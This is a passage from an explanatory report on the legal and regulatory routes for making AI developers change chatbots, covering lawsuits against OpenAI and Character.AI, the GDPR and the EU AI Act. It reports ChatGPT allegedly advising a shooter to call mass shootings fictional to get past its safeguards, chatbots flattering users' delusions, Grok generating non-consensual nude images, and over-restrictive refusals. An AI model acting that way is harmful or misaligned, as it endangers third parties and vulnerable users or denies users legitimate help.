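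The ban didn't keep the shooter off ChatGPT either. She opened a second account, and OpenAI's system for recognising banned users failed to detect it. The company found the account only after her name became public, and then shared it with the police.

O'Leary's letter, dated 26 February, describes several changes:

- **When to call the police.** OpenAI no longer expects a user to have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack before it refers the case. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult decisions. O'Leary says that under the new criteria, OpenAI would have reported the account it banned in June.
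- **Whom to call.** OpenAI promised to set up direct contacts with Canadian police.
- **Returning users.** It promised to get better at detecting banned people who open new accounts, and to review from time to time how sensitive its automated flags are.
- **What ChatGPT tells people in distress.** OpenAI promised to direct more users to helplines in their own country or region.

O'Leary says that OpenAI began revising its referral criteria "several months ago", before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, so the deaths can't have caused all of the revision. The letter followed a meeting with four Canadian ministers, and O'Leary attributes the direct police contacts to their request. It is easier for outsiders to check whether those contacts exist than whether OpenAI now makes better decisions. O'Leary gives no figures for how many users the company refers, or how many of them turn out to be dangerous.

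Sam Altman later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" OpenAI had not alerted the police. David Eby, British Columbia's premier, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient". He has also argued for a national threshold for reporting. In September 2026 he blamed OpenAI for 30 new lawsuits by witnesses, saying the company had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026).

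Outsiders will soon have better evidence of what OpenAI could have known. On 3 December, a federal judge in California ordered that the shooter's ChatGPT conversations be released on 8 December, except for passages about weapons and explosives, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). OpenAI had fought to keep them secret. The dates of the messages will matter, because only those she wrote before June 2025 could have informed the reviewers' decision. The magazine Mother Jones has already reported some exchanges, including one in which ChatGPT allegedly advised her to describe mass shootings as fictional to get around its safeguards.

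### The case against more surveillance

The main objection to having OpenAI report every alarming conversation, even after eight deaths, is that nearly all the people it reported would be harmless. According to Edelson PC, OpenAI told the Globe and Mail that referring users to the police too often could distress a young person if officers arrived unannounced. Such a visit could also endanger a teenager in a mental health crisis. People with violent thoughts might stop mentioning them to a chatbot that could have directed them to help.

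Reviewing more flags also means that more strangers read private conversations. In September 2026, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action accusing OpenAI of misleading them about this, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. They allege that workers at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent. OpenAI is also being sued by people who think it ignored what it found in users' conversations.

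These are strong arguments against scanning more conversations and lowering the threshold for calling the police, but they are much weaker against acting on a report like Doe's. She volunteered the evidence, and it concerned one named account that OpenAI had already examined. To check her claims, staff would have had to read only one man's conversations. They would still need to be careful, because a stalker could use the same form to get his victim banned, but a reviewer could ask for copies of the messages and compare them with the account.

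A court order to drop a customer raises a problem under the First Amendment, the US constitutional protection of free speech, because the government is then restricting his access to a tool for finding and expressing ideas. OpenAI may drop him on its own without violating the amendment, which restricts only the government. At the Doe hearing, OpenAI cited *Packingham v. North Carolina*, in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that kept registered sex offenders off social media. OpenAI argued that barring someone from ChatGPT for every purpose would be far too broad.

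Volokh agrees that the order raises serious First Amendment concerns. He asks whether a court could also make Google cut off a person's Gmail account because he had misused it. He is most troubled that the man was not a party to the case, so the judge blocked his account without hearing from him. Volokh accepts that such an emergency order may be justifiable when a court has found that someone committed a crime and is seriously mentally ill. This order is easier to defend than a permanent ban would be, because it lasted about three weeks and a court had found the man unfit to stand trial. But the man should have a chance to respond at a later hearing.

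Whether a developer must warn anyone is also unsettled. In a lawsuit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

### What a ban leaves in place

Banning Doe's former boyfriend would not stop ChatGPT from writing a scored "psychological report" about another user's former girlfriend. Unless OpenAI also changes the model's training or adds a filter, the next user can make the same request, and the next victim has to find the reporting form herself.

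Harrison Dupré's *Woman Sues OpenAI, Saying ChatGPT Unleashed a Vicious Stalker Against Her* also describes a Pennsylvania man whom prosecutors charged in December 2025 with stalking at least 11 women while ChatGPT reinforced his delusions. Her outlet, Futurism, had identified at least ten cases in which a chatbot fed a user's fixation on another person and abuse, harassment or stalking followed. If the model tends to flatter people with such fixations, a developer that acts only against individual accounts will always be too late to protect some victims.

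In her lawsuit, Doe also asks the court to make OpenAI stop ChatGPT from producing diagnostic-style analyses of identifiable people and add safeguards against reinforcing delusions. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for all users two months before she sued, but there is no evidence that her report played a part. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI executives had admitted internally that they hadn't got the model's harmful effects under control.

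Reports of misuse could still contribute to changes in a model if the developer used conversations from confirmed cases in training. Published figures on bans, where they exist, don't show whether developers do this.

The developer of an open-weight model may not have an account to suspend. The licence may forbid harassment, and the developer could sue a stalker if it learned who he was, but it can't switch off the copy on his computer. If he rents computing power instead, the company that hosts the model can close his account, but he can load the same model elsewhere.

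## What can a lawsuit make a developer change?

Unlike a complaint form, a lawsuit requires a developer to respond. A court can make the developer hand over documents, pay compensation and, in principle, change a product. None of the American cases below has ended with an order to retrain a model. After these lawsuits, developers made most of the changes voluntarily or by agreement, before any judge or jury had decided who was right.

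### What a claimant has to prove

Suppose Leo had not seen the homework app's answer in time, and his daughter had taken the double dose and damaged her liver. To win compensation from OpenAI in an American court, the family would normally have to establish four things:

- **Standing.** The girl suffered a real injury that OpenAI caused and that a court can do something about. In the original story Leo catches the mistake, so nobody is hurt and he probably can't sue.
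- **Duty.** OpenAI owed some care to people in her position.
- **Defect.** The model's design, or the lack of a warning, made it unreasonably dangerous. In a negligence claim, the family would instead have to show that OpenAI was careless.
- **Causation.** She took the pills because of the answer, and a safer design or a proper warning would have prevented the injury.

If the family won, damages would pay for the girl's treatment but would not change the model unless the cost led OpenAI to improve it. An injunction (a court order to do something or to stop doing it) could protect other children, but a judge would have to define the change and find a way to check it. A federal court would also want evidence that the girl was likely to be harmed again. A settlement can include any change that both sides accept, though the terms are often secret.

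Chapman, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Technology Remedies*, reviewed nearly 100 earlier remedies from cases involving technology, tobacco, medicines and other industries. They argue that damages alone rarely prevent future harm when a company can easily afford them. They want courts to ban specific unsafe features, set safer defaults, and appoint independent monitors. They also recommend reporting systems with deadlines and a reply to the person who reported the problem, which Jane Doe lacked when she wrote to OpenAI about her stalker. Half of the eight authors work for Tech Justice Law, a group that sues AI companies, so the paper partly reflects what claimants want.

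The paper includes a precedent for a remedy that applies to the model itself. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid had to delete images from its facial-recognition system and any algorithms it had developed from them. But Chapman and colleagues acknowledge that confirming a company has fully destroyed a model is hard, and that enforcement agencies often lack the staff and skills to check.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

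Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, took his own life in February 2024 after ten months of using Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, which had trained its own model. She also sued its two founders and Google. Her lawyers describe the case as the country's first wrongful-death suit against an AI company.

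In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida allowed almost all of Garcia's claims to proceed. Judge Anne Conway had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, so she decided only whether they would amount to a valid claim if Garcia proved them.

The company's main defence was that users have a First Amendment right to receive a chatbot's words, just as they have a right to read books or play video games. Conway accepted that the company could defend its users' rights. But at that stage she was "not prepared to hold" that the model's output was speech, because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model express anything.

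The company also argued that product liability did not apply because its app was a service. Courts generally don't treat ideas or words as products, so Conway separated the content of the conversations from the design of the app. Garcia could sue over the lack of age checks, the characters' human mannerisms and the lack of a way to report problems. Failing to provide a way to report problems might therefore count as a defect, which gives companies a legal reason to provide one.

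Having physical custody of someone can create a duty to prevent their suicide, but Garcia conceded that the defendants never had custody of Sewell. Conway found it sufficient for a duty that they had allegedly released an app with a foreseeable risk they could control.

### The attempt to reach Google

Garcia gave two reasons for holding Google responsible for Character.AI, which another company ran. One was that Google had supplied a component, since Character.AI's founders had allegedly built the underlying model while working at Google. A component's maker can be liable if the component was defective and caused the harm, or if the maker substantially helped to integrate it into the finished product and that integration made the product defective.

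Conway found that using technology similar to what Google had already made public would not be enough to support the claim. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and computing services without which the app could not have existed, and Conway allowed the claim to proceed on that basis.

Garcia also argued that Google had knowingly helped Character Technologies do wrong. That claim requires actual knowledge and substantial assistance, and routine business services don't count. Garcia pointed to internal research at Google on the dangers of its earlier chatbot model, and to cloud services that Google had tailored to the start-up's needs. Conway let this claim proceed too.

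According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, Google strongly disagreed with the ruling and denied having made any part of the app. Google and Character Technologies later settled before trial, so no jury tested the allegations and no appeals court reviewed the ruling, which doesn't bind other courts.

The component argument may fit Leo's case better than Google's, because an OpenAI model is plainly part of the homework app. His family would still have to show that the model itself was defective. If the vendor bought the same access as every other customer, the family would struggle to prove that OpenAI had substantially helped to build the app.

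Not all lawyers found Conway's reasoning convincing. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's law blog, argues that the judge was confused by the sad facts, the new technology and her uncertainty about it. A commentary from AEI, a think tank, describes a "mountain" of precedent for dismissing claims that media caused a suicide or killing. It also sets out the company's objection that the order Garcia wanted would fundamentally alter the chatbot and so limit what other users could receive. That objection is serious against a broad injunction but much weaker against an order to check ages or add a report button.

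### Raine v. OpenAI and the suits that followed

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), their claims include wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability. They allege that OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm.

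OpenAI answered in November 2025 with three defences that will probably recur. It argued that Adam had misused ChatGPT by getting around its safeguards and using it without a parent's permission. It disputed causation, saying his suicidal thoughts went back years and ChatGPT had directed him to help more than 100 times. It also relied on its terms of use, under which people use the service at their own risk.

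The misuse defence depends partly on how easy the safeguards were to bypass. If a teenager could bypass them by saying he was writing a story, a court might find that OpenAI should have expected this misuse. Causation is harder for the family to prove, because nobody can observe what Adam would have done without ChatGPT. However, the conversations are unusually detailed evidence of what influenced him.

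Other families and users filed similar suits. On 3 February 2026, the Superior Court of California combined 12 of them under one judge in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The petition to combine them describes persistent memory, flattery and humanlike empathy as design features that fostered dependence. Like Garcia's lawyers, these claimants are trying to keep the argument on design rather than the content of speech.

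Combining the cases saves money and avoids contradictory rulings, but it also takes time. The order paused all 12 cases and blocked new motions over evidence until a coordinating judge was appointed. Adam's father had opposed combining them, while OpenAI supported it. By July there were about two dozen suits, and lawyers expected at least 50 (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). The litigation could last for years.

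In October Tech Justice Law (2026) announced new suits, one over the death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib and two from adults who say ChatGPT caused them to develop psychosis. Another family alleges that ChatGPT designed a schedule for their daughter to come off the epilepsy medicine that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

Survivors with purely psychological injuries may find it harder to sue in some states. In a case about online gambling, a federal court held that New York law requires physical injury for product liability claims, according to Mondaq.

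Someone other than the chatbot's user can bring a claim. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Fortune (2025) reported that her estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had intensified his delusions and directed them at her. According to the Daily Journal (2026), his own estate sued separately over his suicide, and in April 2026 a federal judge refused to make that case wait for her estate's case in state court. OpenAI can cite the terms Soelberg accepted, but they are a poor defence against a claim for his mother's death.

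### What discovery brings to light

If a case survives the first attempts to dismiss it, each side can demand relevant documents and question witnesses under oath. This process, called discovery, could show whether OpenAI's staff had warned about a danger, what the tests had found and why the company released the model anyway. People can't get this information by filing a complaint form. In the Doe case, a judge ordered OpenAI to hand over the stalker's conversations within days.

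Discovery can also show whether a remedy is likely to work. In lawsuits against social media companies, internal documents showed that people use safety features far more when the features are on by default, according to Chapman and colleagues. An optional parental control may therefore achieve little overall, even if it works perfectly for the families who set it up.

Discovery can be painful for claimants. OpenAI asked the Raine family for a list of everyone who had attended Adam's memorial, along with videos and eulogies, the Financial Times reported in October 2025. A settlement can also end discovery before the public learns much. Claims about what Google knew were central to Garcia's case against the company, but the case settled before the evidence could come out at trial.

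### Did the lawsuits change the chatbots?

Both companies introduced protections in the months after families sued them.

| Date | Lawsuit | Product change |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues Character Technologies and Google | Character.AI announces new safety measures for minors |
| 26 August 2025 | The Raines sue OpenAI | OpenAI lists safeguards that it hopes to improve |
| 29 September 2025 | | OpenAI introduces parental controls |
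| October 2025 | | OpenAI reports that it has retrained ChatGPT's default model to respond better to distress |
| November 2025 | Seven more suits against OpenAI | Character.AI stops open-ended chats for under-18s |
| January 2026 | Character Technologies and Google agree to settle with Garcia | OpenAI begins estimating users' ages to apply protections for teenagers |
| June 2026 | Florida sues OpenAI | |
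| August 2026 | | OpenAI announces ChatGPT for Teens |
| 14 October 2026 | Eight more states sue OpenAI | |

Most of these are system changes, but the retraining in October 2025 was a model change. OpenAI described it in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). More than 170 mental health experts had helped, and the company gave these results:

- On more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, the new model behaved as OpenAI wanted 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version of GPT-5.
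- Experts who compared its answers with GPT-4o's found 52% fewer undesirable ones on the same subject.
- In real conversations about suicide and self-harm, OpenAI estimated that undesirable answers had fallen by 65%.

OpenAI wrote the standard, chose the test conversations and used automated grading for the 91% figure. The experts who judged the answers agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so the standard is debatable. The figures measure what ChatGPT wrote, not whether fewer people were hurt. Still, the rise from 77% to 91% is large, and the change in ChatGPT's answers also applied to people who had never complained.

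OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users, or over a million of the more than 800 million it had at the time, have conversations that include explicit signs of suicidal planning. OpenAI chose its test conversations for their difficulty, so the 9% failure rate in those tests doesn't show how many of these users got a bad answer. But even a small failure rate would affect many people.

The timing is good evidence that the lawsuits affected when the companies spoke. OpenAI published its list of safeguards on the day the Raines sued, and said recent "heartbreaking cases" had made it important to share more now. According to Futurism, Character.AI responded to the Garcia ruling by pointing to safety updates it had issued after news of her suit.

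The evidence that the lawsuits caused the changes is weaker. Retraining with the help of 170 experts takes preparation, and OpenAI had already presented lower emotional reliance as an improvement in GPT-5, which it released before the Raines sued. Journalists and public officials were also asking about the same deaths. When Character.AI announced its limit for minors, it mentioned news reports and questions from regulators, but not lawsuits. The companies may also have wanted to reassure parents or future juries. Internal emails could show which of these motives led to the changes, which is another reason discovery matters.

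My best reading of the sequence would be that litigation sped up work that was partly under way.

### Nine states against OpenAI

State attorneys general do not need to have lost a relative to sue. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits on 14 October 2026, with long passages in common. Florida had sued in June, so nine state courts will consider many of the same claims.

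The states mainly accuse OpenAI of promising safety, especially to parents, while offering harmful products. Their examples include encouragement of suicide and violence, dangerous medical advice and bad tax advice. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent. Iowa has added a separate claim about how the company tests autonomous agents.

A state suing OpenAI for deception generally doesn't have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death, which is the hardest part of the Raines' case. It only has to prove that OpenAI misled consumers. But OpenAI could fix a misleading promise by rewriting it, without changing the model. The states also argue that flattery and imitated emotion manipulate users, and a court that accepted this argument would have a reason to order a change in how ChatGPT behaves.

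In its reply, quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI pointed to its "industry-leading age-specific protections" and asked for policies that cover the whole industry. It has a point, since an order against OpenAI would not protect a teenager who uses another company's chatbot. The states may still expect suing one company to bring results, because similar consumer-protection claims won $942 million from Meta.

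### Defamation and the blocked names

People who sue over false chatbot output about them have had less success. In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and the summary included a false claim that Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, had embezzled money from a gun-rights group. The journalist checked the claim and didn't publish it. Walters sued OpenAI.

A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI against Walters in May 2025. She found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken ChatGPT's answer as fact, because ChatGPT warned about errors and the journalist quickly discovered that the answer was wrong. She also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent, or that it knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the truth, which a public figure must prove. Walters had suffered no actual loss and had never asked OpenAI for a correction.

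The result seems fair on these facts. But a general warning helps OpenAI more than the person the false answer is about. Walters never agreed to the warning, and a less careful reader, such as an employer checking a job candidate, might have believed the answer and never told Walters.

Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, got a faster result without a trial. ChatGPT had falsely claimed that he went to prison over a bribery scandal he had helped expose. He threatened to sue in 2023, and OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from repeating the claim. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped mid-response whenever it was about to write certain names, including Hood's and Jonathan Turley's. Turley is a law professor whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of sexual harassment.

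ChatGPT's behaviour looked like a filter that checks for a name and ends the reply. Adding such a filter is quick and dependable, but it doesn't correct the model, which may still produce the false story in another company's product that lacks the filter. ChatGPT also could not write about other people called Brian Hood, or help them with a letter that included their own name. "David Mayer" was blocked too, which OpenAI attributed to a mistake by one of its tools.

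Settlements can go beyond what a judge would order. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta in 2025 because its chatbot had falsely linked him to the attack on the US Capitol. Meta settled within months, and he became an adviser to the company on political bias in its AI, which is access that few people wronged by a chatbot could expect.

### Copyright: a filter and $1.5 billion

Copyright owners have had more leverage than injured families. Concord, Universal and other music publishers sued Anthropic in October 2023, partly because Claude reproduced song lyrics. Under an agreement that a judge approved in January 2025, Anthropic must keep its existing guardrails against reproducing lyrics and apply them to new models. If the publishers report that the guardrails have failed, Anthropic must investigate promptly and answer in writing.

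That is a much better way to complain than Doe or Leo has, and a court can enforce it. But the agreement limits what Claude writes and does not require Anthropic to remove the lyrics from the model. Two months later, the judge refused to bar Anthropic from training on the publishers' lyrics while the case continued.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued Anthropic over its use of their books. Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training a model on books could be fair use, which needs no permission, but that Anthropic had no right to build a permanent library from more than seven million pirated copies. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books. The settlement received final approval in July 2026, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026).

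| | Concord agreement | Bartz settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Money | None for the guardrails | $1.5 billion |
| What Anthropic must do | Keep and extend its guardrails against reproducing lyrics | Destroy the pirated files |
| Effect on Claude's answers | Limits on reproducing lyrics | None required |
| Retraining or deletion of a model | Not required | Not required |

The agreement with the large payment therefore did not require any change to Claude, while the one without a payment protects the publishers whenever someone asks for a song. The threat of damages may still affect how developers obtain books for later models.

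Much of the authors' leverage came from the size of the possible award. American copyright law allows between $750 and $150,000 per work, with the highest amounts reserved for deliberate infringement, and owners don't have to prove what each copy cost them. For 480,000 books, the total would be between $360 million and $72 billion. Injured families have no such range set by law and must prove their losses one case at a time. Lyrics are also easier to filter than bad advice, because software can compare an answer with a known text.

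Evidence from one lawsuit can also lead to another. The music publishers learned from the Bartz case that Anthropic had downloaded pirated books in bulk, and in January 2026 they filed a second suit that included piracy claims.

In November 2025 a Munich court found that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics and that storing them in the models was itself a form of copying. If higher courts agree, filtering the models' output might not be enough to comply.

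### The new European rules on defective products

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A person harmed by a product must prove that it was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but does not have to prove that the company was careless.

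In Europe, Leo's family could claim against the homework app's vendor as the manufacturer. They could also claim against OpenAI if the vendor had built OpenAI's model into the app as a component and a defect in the model made the app defective. Each company could be liable for the full amount, so the family would not have to divide the blame between them. Neither company could use its terms of service to exclude this liability. The directive does not cover free and open-source software that its makers supply outside a commercial activity.

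The rules on evidence may help the family most. Once the family has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible, a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the family can show that the defect or link is likely. The company can try to rebut these presumptions. These rules would suit a case in which nobody outside OpenAI and the vendor can reconstruct why the model gave its answer.

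The directive covers a limited set of harms:

| Harm | Covered? |
|---|---|
| A child is poisoned after following an app's advice | Yes, if the app was defective |
| A user develops a medically recognised mental illness | Yes, if a defect caused it |
| A user is upset but not ill | No |
| An AI agent destroys somebody's family photographs | Yes, as a loss of private data |
| A fraudster uses a cloned voice to take somebody's savings | No, because the loss is purely financial |
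| Hiring software discriminates against Dana | No |
| A chatbot damages somebody's reputation | No |

Dana would need discrimination or data-protection law instead. In the United States, the claimant in *Mobley v. Workday* is suing a vendor of hiring software under discrimination law.

Chatbot claims may also face the objection that the directive does not treat information as a product. In 2021 the EU's highest court ruled that a newspaper was not a defective product, even though a reader was harmed by following its advice to leave grated horseradish on her skin for hours. A developer could argue that bad advice from a chatbot is no different. The claimant could reply that the defect lies in the software that generates the advice, much as the court in Garcia separated the app's design from its words.

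A successful claim under the directive leads only to compensation. A court can't use the directive to order a developer to change its model, though a developer that expects repeated claims would have a reason to change it.

### Could liability make chatbots too cautious?

Developers may respond to lawsuits by refusing harmless requests. Suppose a question about medicine leads to a successful claim with probability *p*, the claim costs *L*, and the developer earns *v* from answering. If it considers only money, it will refuse when:

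*p* × *L* > *v*

In a hypothetical example, one answer in 10 million leads to a $5 million claim, an average cost of 50 cents per answer. The developer earns only one cent per answer, so it refuses to answer. But if the answer is worth a dollar to the average user, the refusal does more harm than good. The developer counts the user's benefit only to the extent that people pay more for a helpful chatbot or leave an unhelpful one.

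Without liability, the opposite problem arises, because the developer earns its cent while the injured person bears the loss. Courts can reduce both problems by making the developer pay only if it failed to take reasonable precautions. The developer also has better options than refusing to answer, such as giving the safe dose and telling the user when to call a doctor.

Some evidence supports this concern. Sam Altman wrote in October 2025 that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health, which made it less useful to many people without mental health problems. He planned to relax the restrictions. Character.AI's restriction was even less targeted, ending open-ended conversations for all minors, including those who had come to no harm.

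## What can a regulator compel after a complaint?

A regulator can force a company to hand over documents without suing it first, and can fine it for harming people who never complained. Some can also ask a court to block a service. Complaining to a regulator is normally free and doesn't require a lawyer. But a regulator can enforce only the laws it is responsible for, and many of those laws apply to whoever runs a website or makes a decision, not necessarily to the developer.

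### Rights over personal data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies in the European Union and Norway, covers almost any information about an identifiable person, including false information. People can demand that an organisation give them a copy of the data it holds about them (access), correct mistakes, and in some circumstances delete data (erasure). They can also object to certain uses of their data, such as training a model. The organisation normally has a month to answer. If it refuses, the person can complain to the national data protection authority, which can order the organisation to comply.

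These requests go to the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. If Dana had applied for her job in Europe, the controller would be the employer. The vendor and the developer would usually be "processors", which handle her data on the employer's behalf. She could ask the employer for the AI summary of her CV, see that three years were missing and demand a correction. She wouldn't need to know the developer's name, but the correction wouldn't change the model.

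Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, could complain about OpenAI directly because ChatGPT is OpenAI's own product. According to the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*, ChatGPT falsely told him that he had killed two of his sons and gone to prison for 21 years. The Vienna privacy group noyb filed a complaint for him with Norway's data protection authority on 20 March 2025, relying on the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate.

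noyb had already filed a complaint in 2024 over a wrong date of birth. OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date and could only block certain prompts, according to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*.

### Why one false fact is hard to correct

A clerk can correct a date of birth in a database because it sits in one field, but a language model has no such field. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters, until the model predicts the next word well, and the same parameters help it write about millions of people. When somebody asks for a date of birth, the model calculates how likely each possible next word is and usually produces one of the likelier ones. If its training text rarely mentioned the person, no date will be much likelier than the others, but the model may still give one.

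OpenAI could train the model further on the right date. The correction might work for "When was she born?" but fail for "How old is she?", or for the same question in Norwegian. It might also change answers about people with similar names. Holmen's case is even harder because the claim that he committed murder probably wasn't in the training text, so there is no false sentence to delete. Training the model on statements that Holmen killed nobody might even strengthen the link between his name and murder.

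The right of access has the same problem. OpenAI can give users a copy of their saved conversations, but it can't list everything a model might write about them.

ChatGPT no longer produces the false story about Holmen. Heise online reports that noyb attributes this to ChatGPT's ability to search the internet. Like the filter on Brian Hood's name, search changes only the system around the model, so the model could still produce the story in a product without search.

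Neither case seems to have led to a final enforcement decision by March 2026, a year after Holmen's complaint. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes Italy's fine against OpenAI as the only final action of its kind in Europe, and a court had just annulled it.

### Italy's emergency order and its fine

Italy had more success with an earlier emergency order. On 20 March 2023, a data breach let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, began its case ten days later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026). The Garante imposed an emergency ban, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy.

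In April the Garante listed what OpenAI had to do before ChatGPT could return. OpenAI had to give people, including those who had never used ChatGPT, a way to object to training on their data and a way to have false statements about them corrected or, if that was technically impossible, erased. ChatGPT came back on 28 April. OpenAI gave Europeans, including those who didn't use ChatGPT, a form to object to training on their data and a way to request the erasure of inaccurate information. It told the Garante that correcting such information was not yet technically possible.

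The ban led OpenAI to add new forms for contacting it within about four weeks. Anyone could check that the forms existed, but it is much harder to check what OpenAI does with the requests.

The Garante kept investigating and in December 2024 announced a €15 million fine, as ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* reported. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* lists the alleged violations, including training without a legal basis, a poor privacy policy, a lack of age checks and a failure to report the breach to the authority. OpenAI also had to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media, but the penalties did not include any change to the model.

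A court in Rome suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026. The court ruled on only the first of OpenAI's ten objections, finding that Italy had no authority to judge the company. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) points out that this is different from finding OpenAI innocent.

OpenAI had no office in the EU at the time of the breach, but it later made Ireland its European base. Under the GDPR, the authority in the country where a company has its main European office normally leads cross-border cases. This spares companies from contradictory orders in 27 countries. It also lets them choose their main regulator, which may have few staff available for a complaint from Norway or Italy.

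### Who may complain under the EU AI Act

The AI Act creates three further routes, and each is for different people.

| Provision | Who can use it | Who receives the complaint or request | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 85 | Any person or organisation with reason to think someone has broken the Act | A national market surveillance authority | Since 2 August 2026 |
| Article 86 | A person whom a decision based on a high-risk system's output significantly affects, in a way they consider harmful | The deployer, such as an employer | For hiring, in practice from 2 December 2027 |
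| Article 89 | A "downstream provider", such as a vendor that builds on another company's model | The EU's AI Office | Since 2 August 2026 |

Dana could complain under Article 85, but she would have to point to a rule that somebody had broken. The postponed rules for hiring software don't apply until December 2027, and those for high-risk AI built into products such as medical devices apply from 2 August 2028.

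Article 85 of the AI Act also gives complainants weaker rights than the GDPR does. Under the GDPR, a data protection authority must tell people what has happened to their complaint, and they can go to court if it ignores them. Under the AI Act, a national authority must take complaints into account in its work, but Article 85 doesn't entitle the complainant to a decision.

Under Article 86, Dana could ask the employer to explain what part the AI system played in her rejection and the main reasons for the decision. She might learn that the recruiter had read only a summary, but the employer wouldn't have to name the developer. The employer could also argue, as it could under New York City's rules, that the recruiter made the decision.

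A complaint under Article 89 is the most direct route to the developer. It goes to the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models and can demand documents, test a model, ask the developer to restrict or withdraw it, and fine a developer that refuses. But Article 89 gives the right to complain to vendors. A vendor must explain which provision it thinks the developer has violated, and it may hesitate to report a supplier it depends on. Dana can also write to the AI Office but has no comparable right to complain.

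### China's duty to correct the model

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since 15 August 2023, come closer to what Dana wants. Companies that offer such services to the public must provide an easy way to complain, publish their procedure and response times, and tell people the outcome. OpenAI promises less to people who use its public content form. Under the Measures, people can also ask companies to correct or delete their personal information.

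If a provider discovers illegal content, it must stop generating it, remove it, report it to the authorities and correct the problem, for example by training the model further. A draft from April 2023 set a three-month deadline for that training, but the final version has none. Dropping the deadline was sensible because it is hard to correct one fact without disturbing others, but it also makes it easier for a provider to add a filter and leave the model unchanged.

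The duty falls on whoever provides the service. A provider that rents another company's model may be unable to retrain it, and would then have to refer the problem to that company.

There is little public evidence of how often a complaint in China leads to a model change. The rules require companies to publish how they handle complaints, but not how many they receive or what they change as a result. "Illegal content" in China also includes political speech that the government forbids, so the duty that could help someone like Holmen could also make a developer train its model to stop criticising the state.

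### How Grok flooded X with sexualised images

In January 2026, regulators in many countries had to respond to the same fault in Grok, xAI's chatbot. Grok has an account on the social network X, and Elon Musk controlled both companies. xAI launched an image-editing feature on 29 December 2025, according to PPC Land's *Dutch court bans Grok from generating non consensual nude images* (2026). Users found that they could reply to a woman's photo and ask Grok to undress her, and Grok would post the result publicly.

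Victims of these public edits could, unusually, see the request, the image and the name of the chatbot that had made it. Other victims had less information. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*, describes a lawsuit by three teenagers in Tennessee. The abusers had taken one girl's pictures from her school yearbook and a homecoming event.

CCDH, the group that had tested OpenAI's reporting form, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. It took a random sample of 20,000 images from about 4.6 million and scaled up the results. The 23,000 figure is based on only about 100 images in the sample, so chance alone could make it a fifth too high or too low. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) mistakenly presents it as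 a minimum, writing of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The total of 3 million is very large even allowing for uncertainty, but it doesn't show how many images depicted a real person who had not agreed to it.

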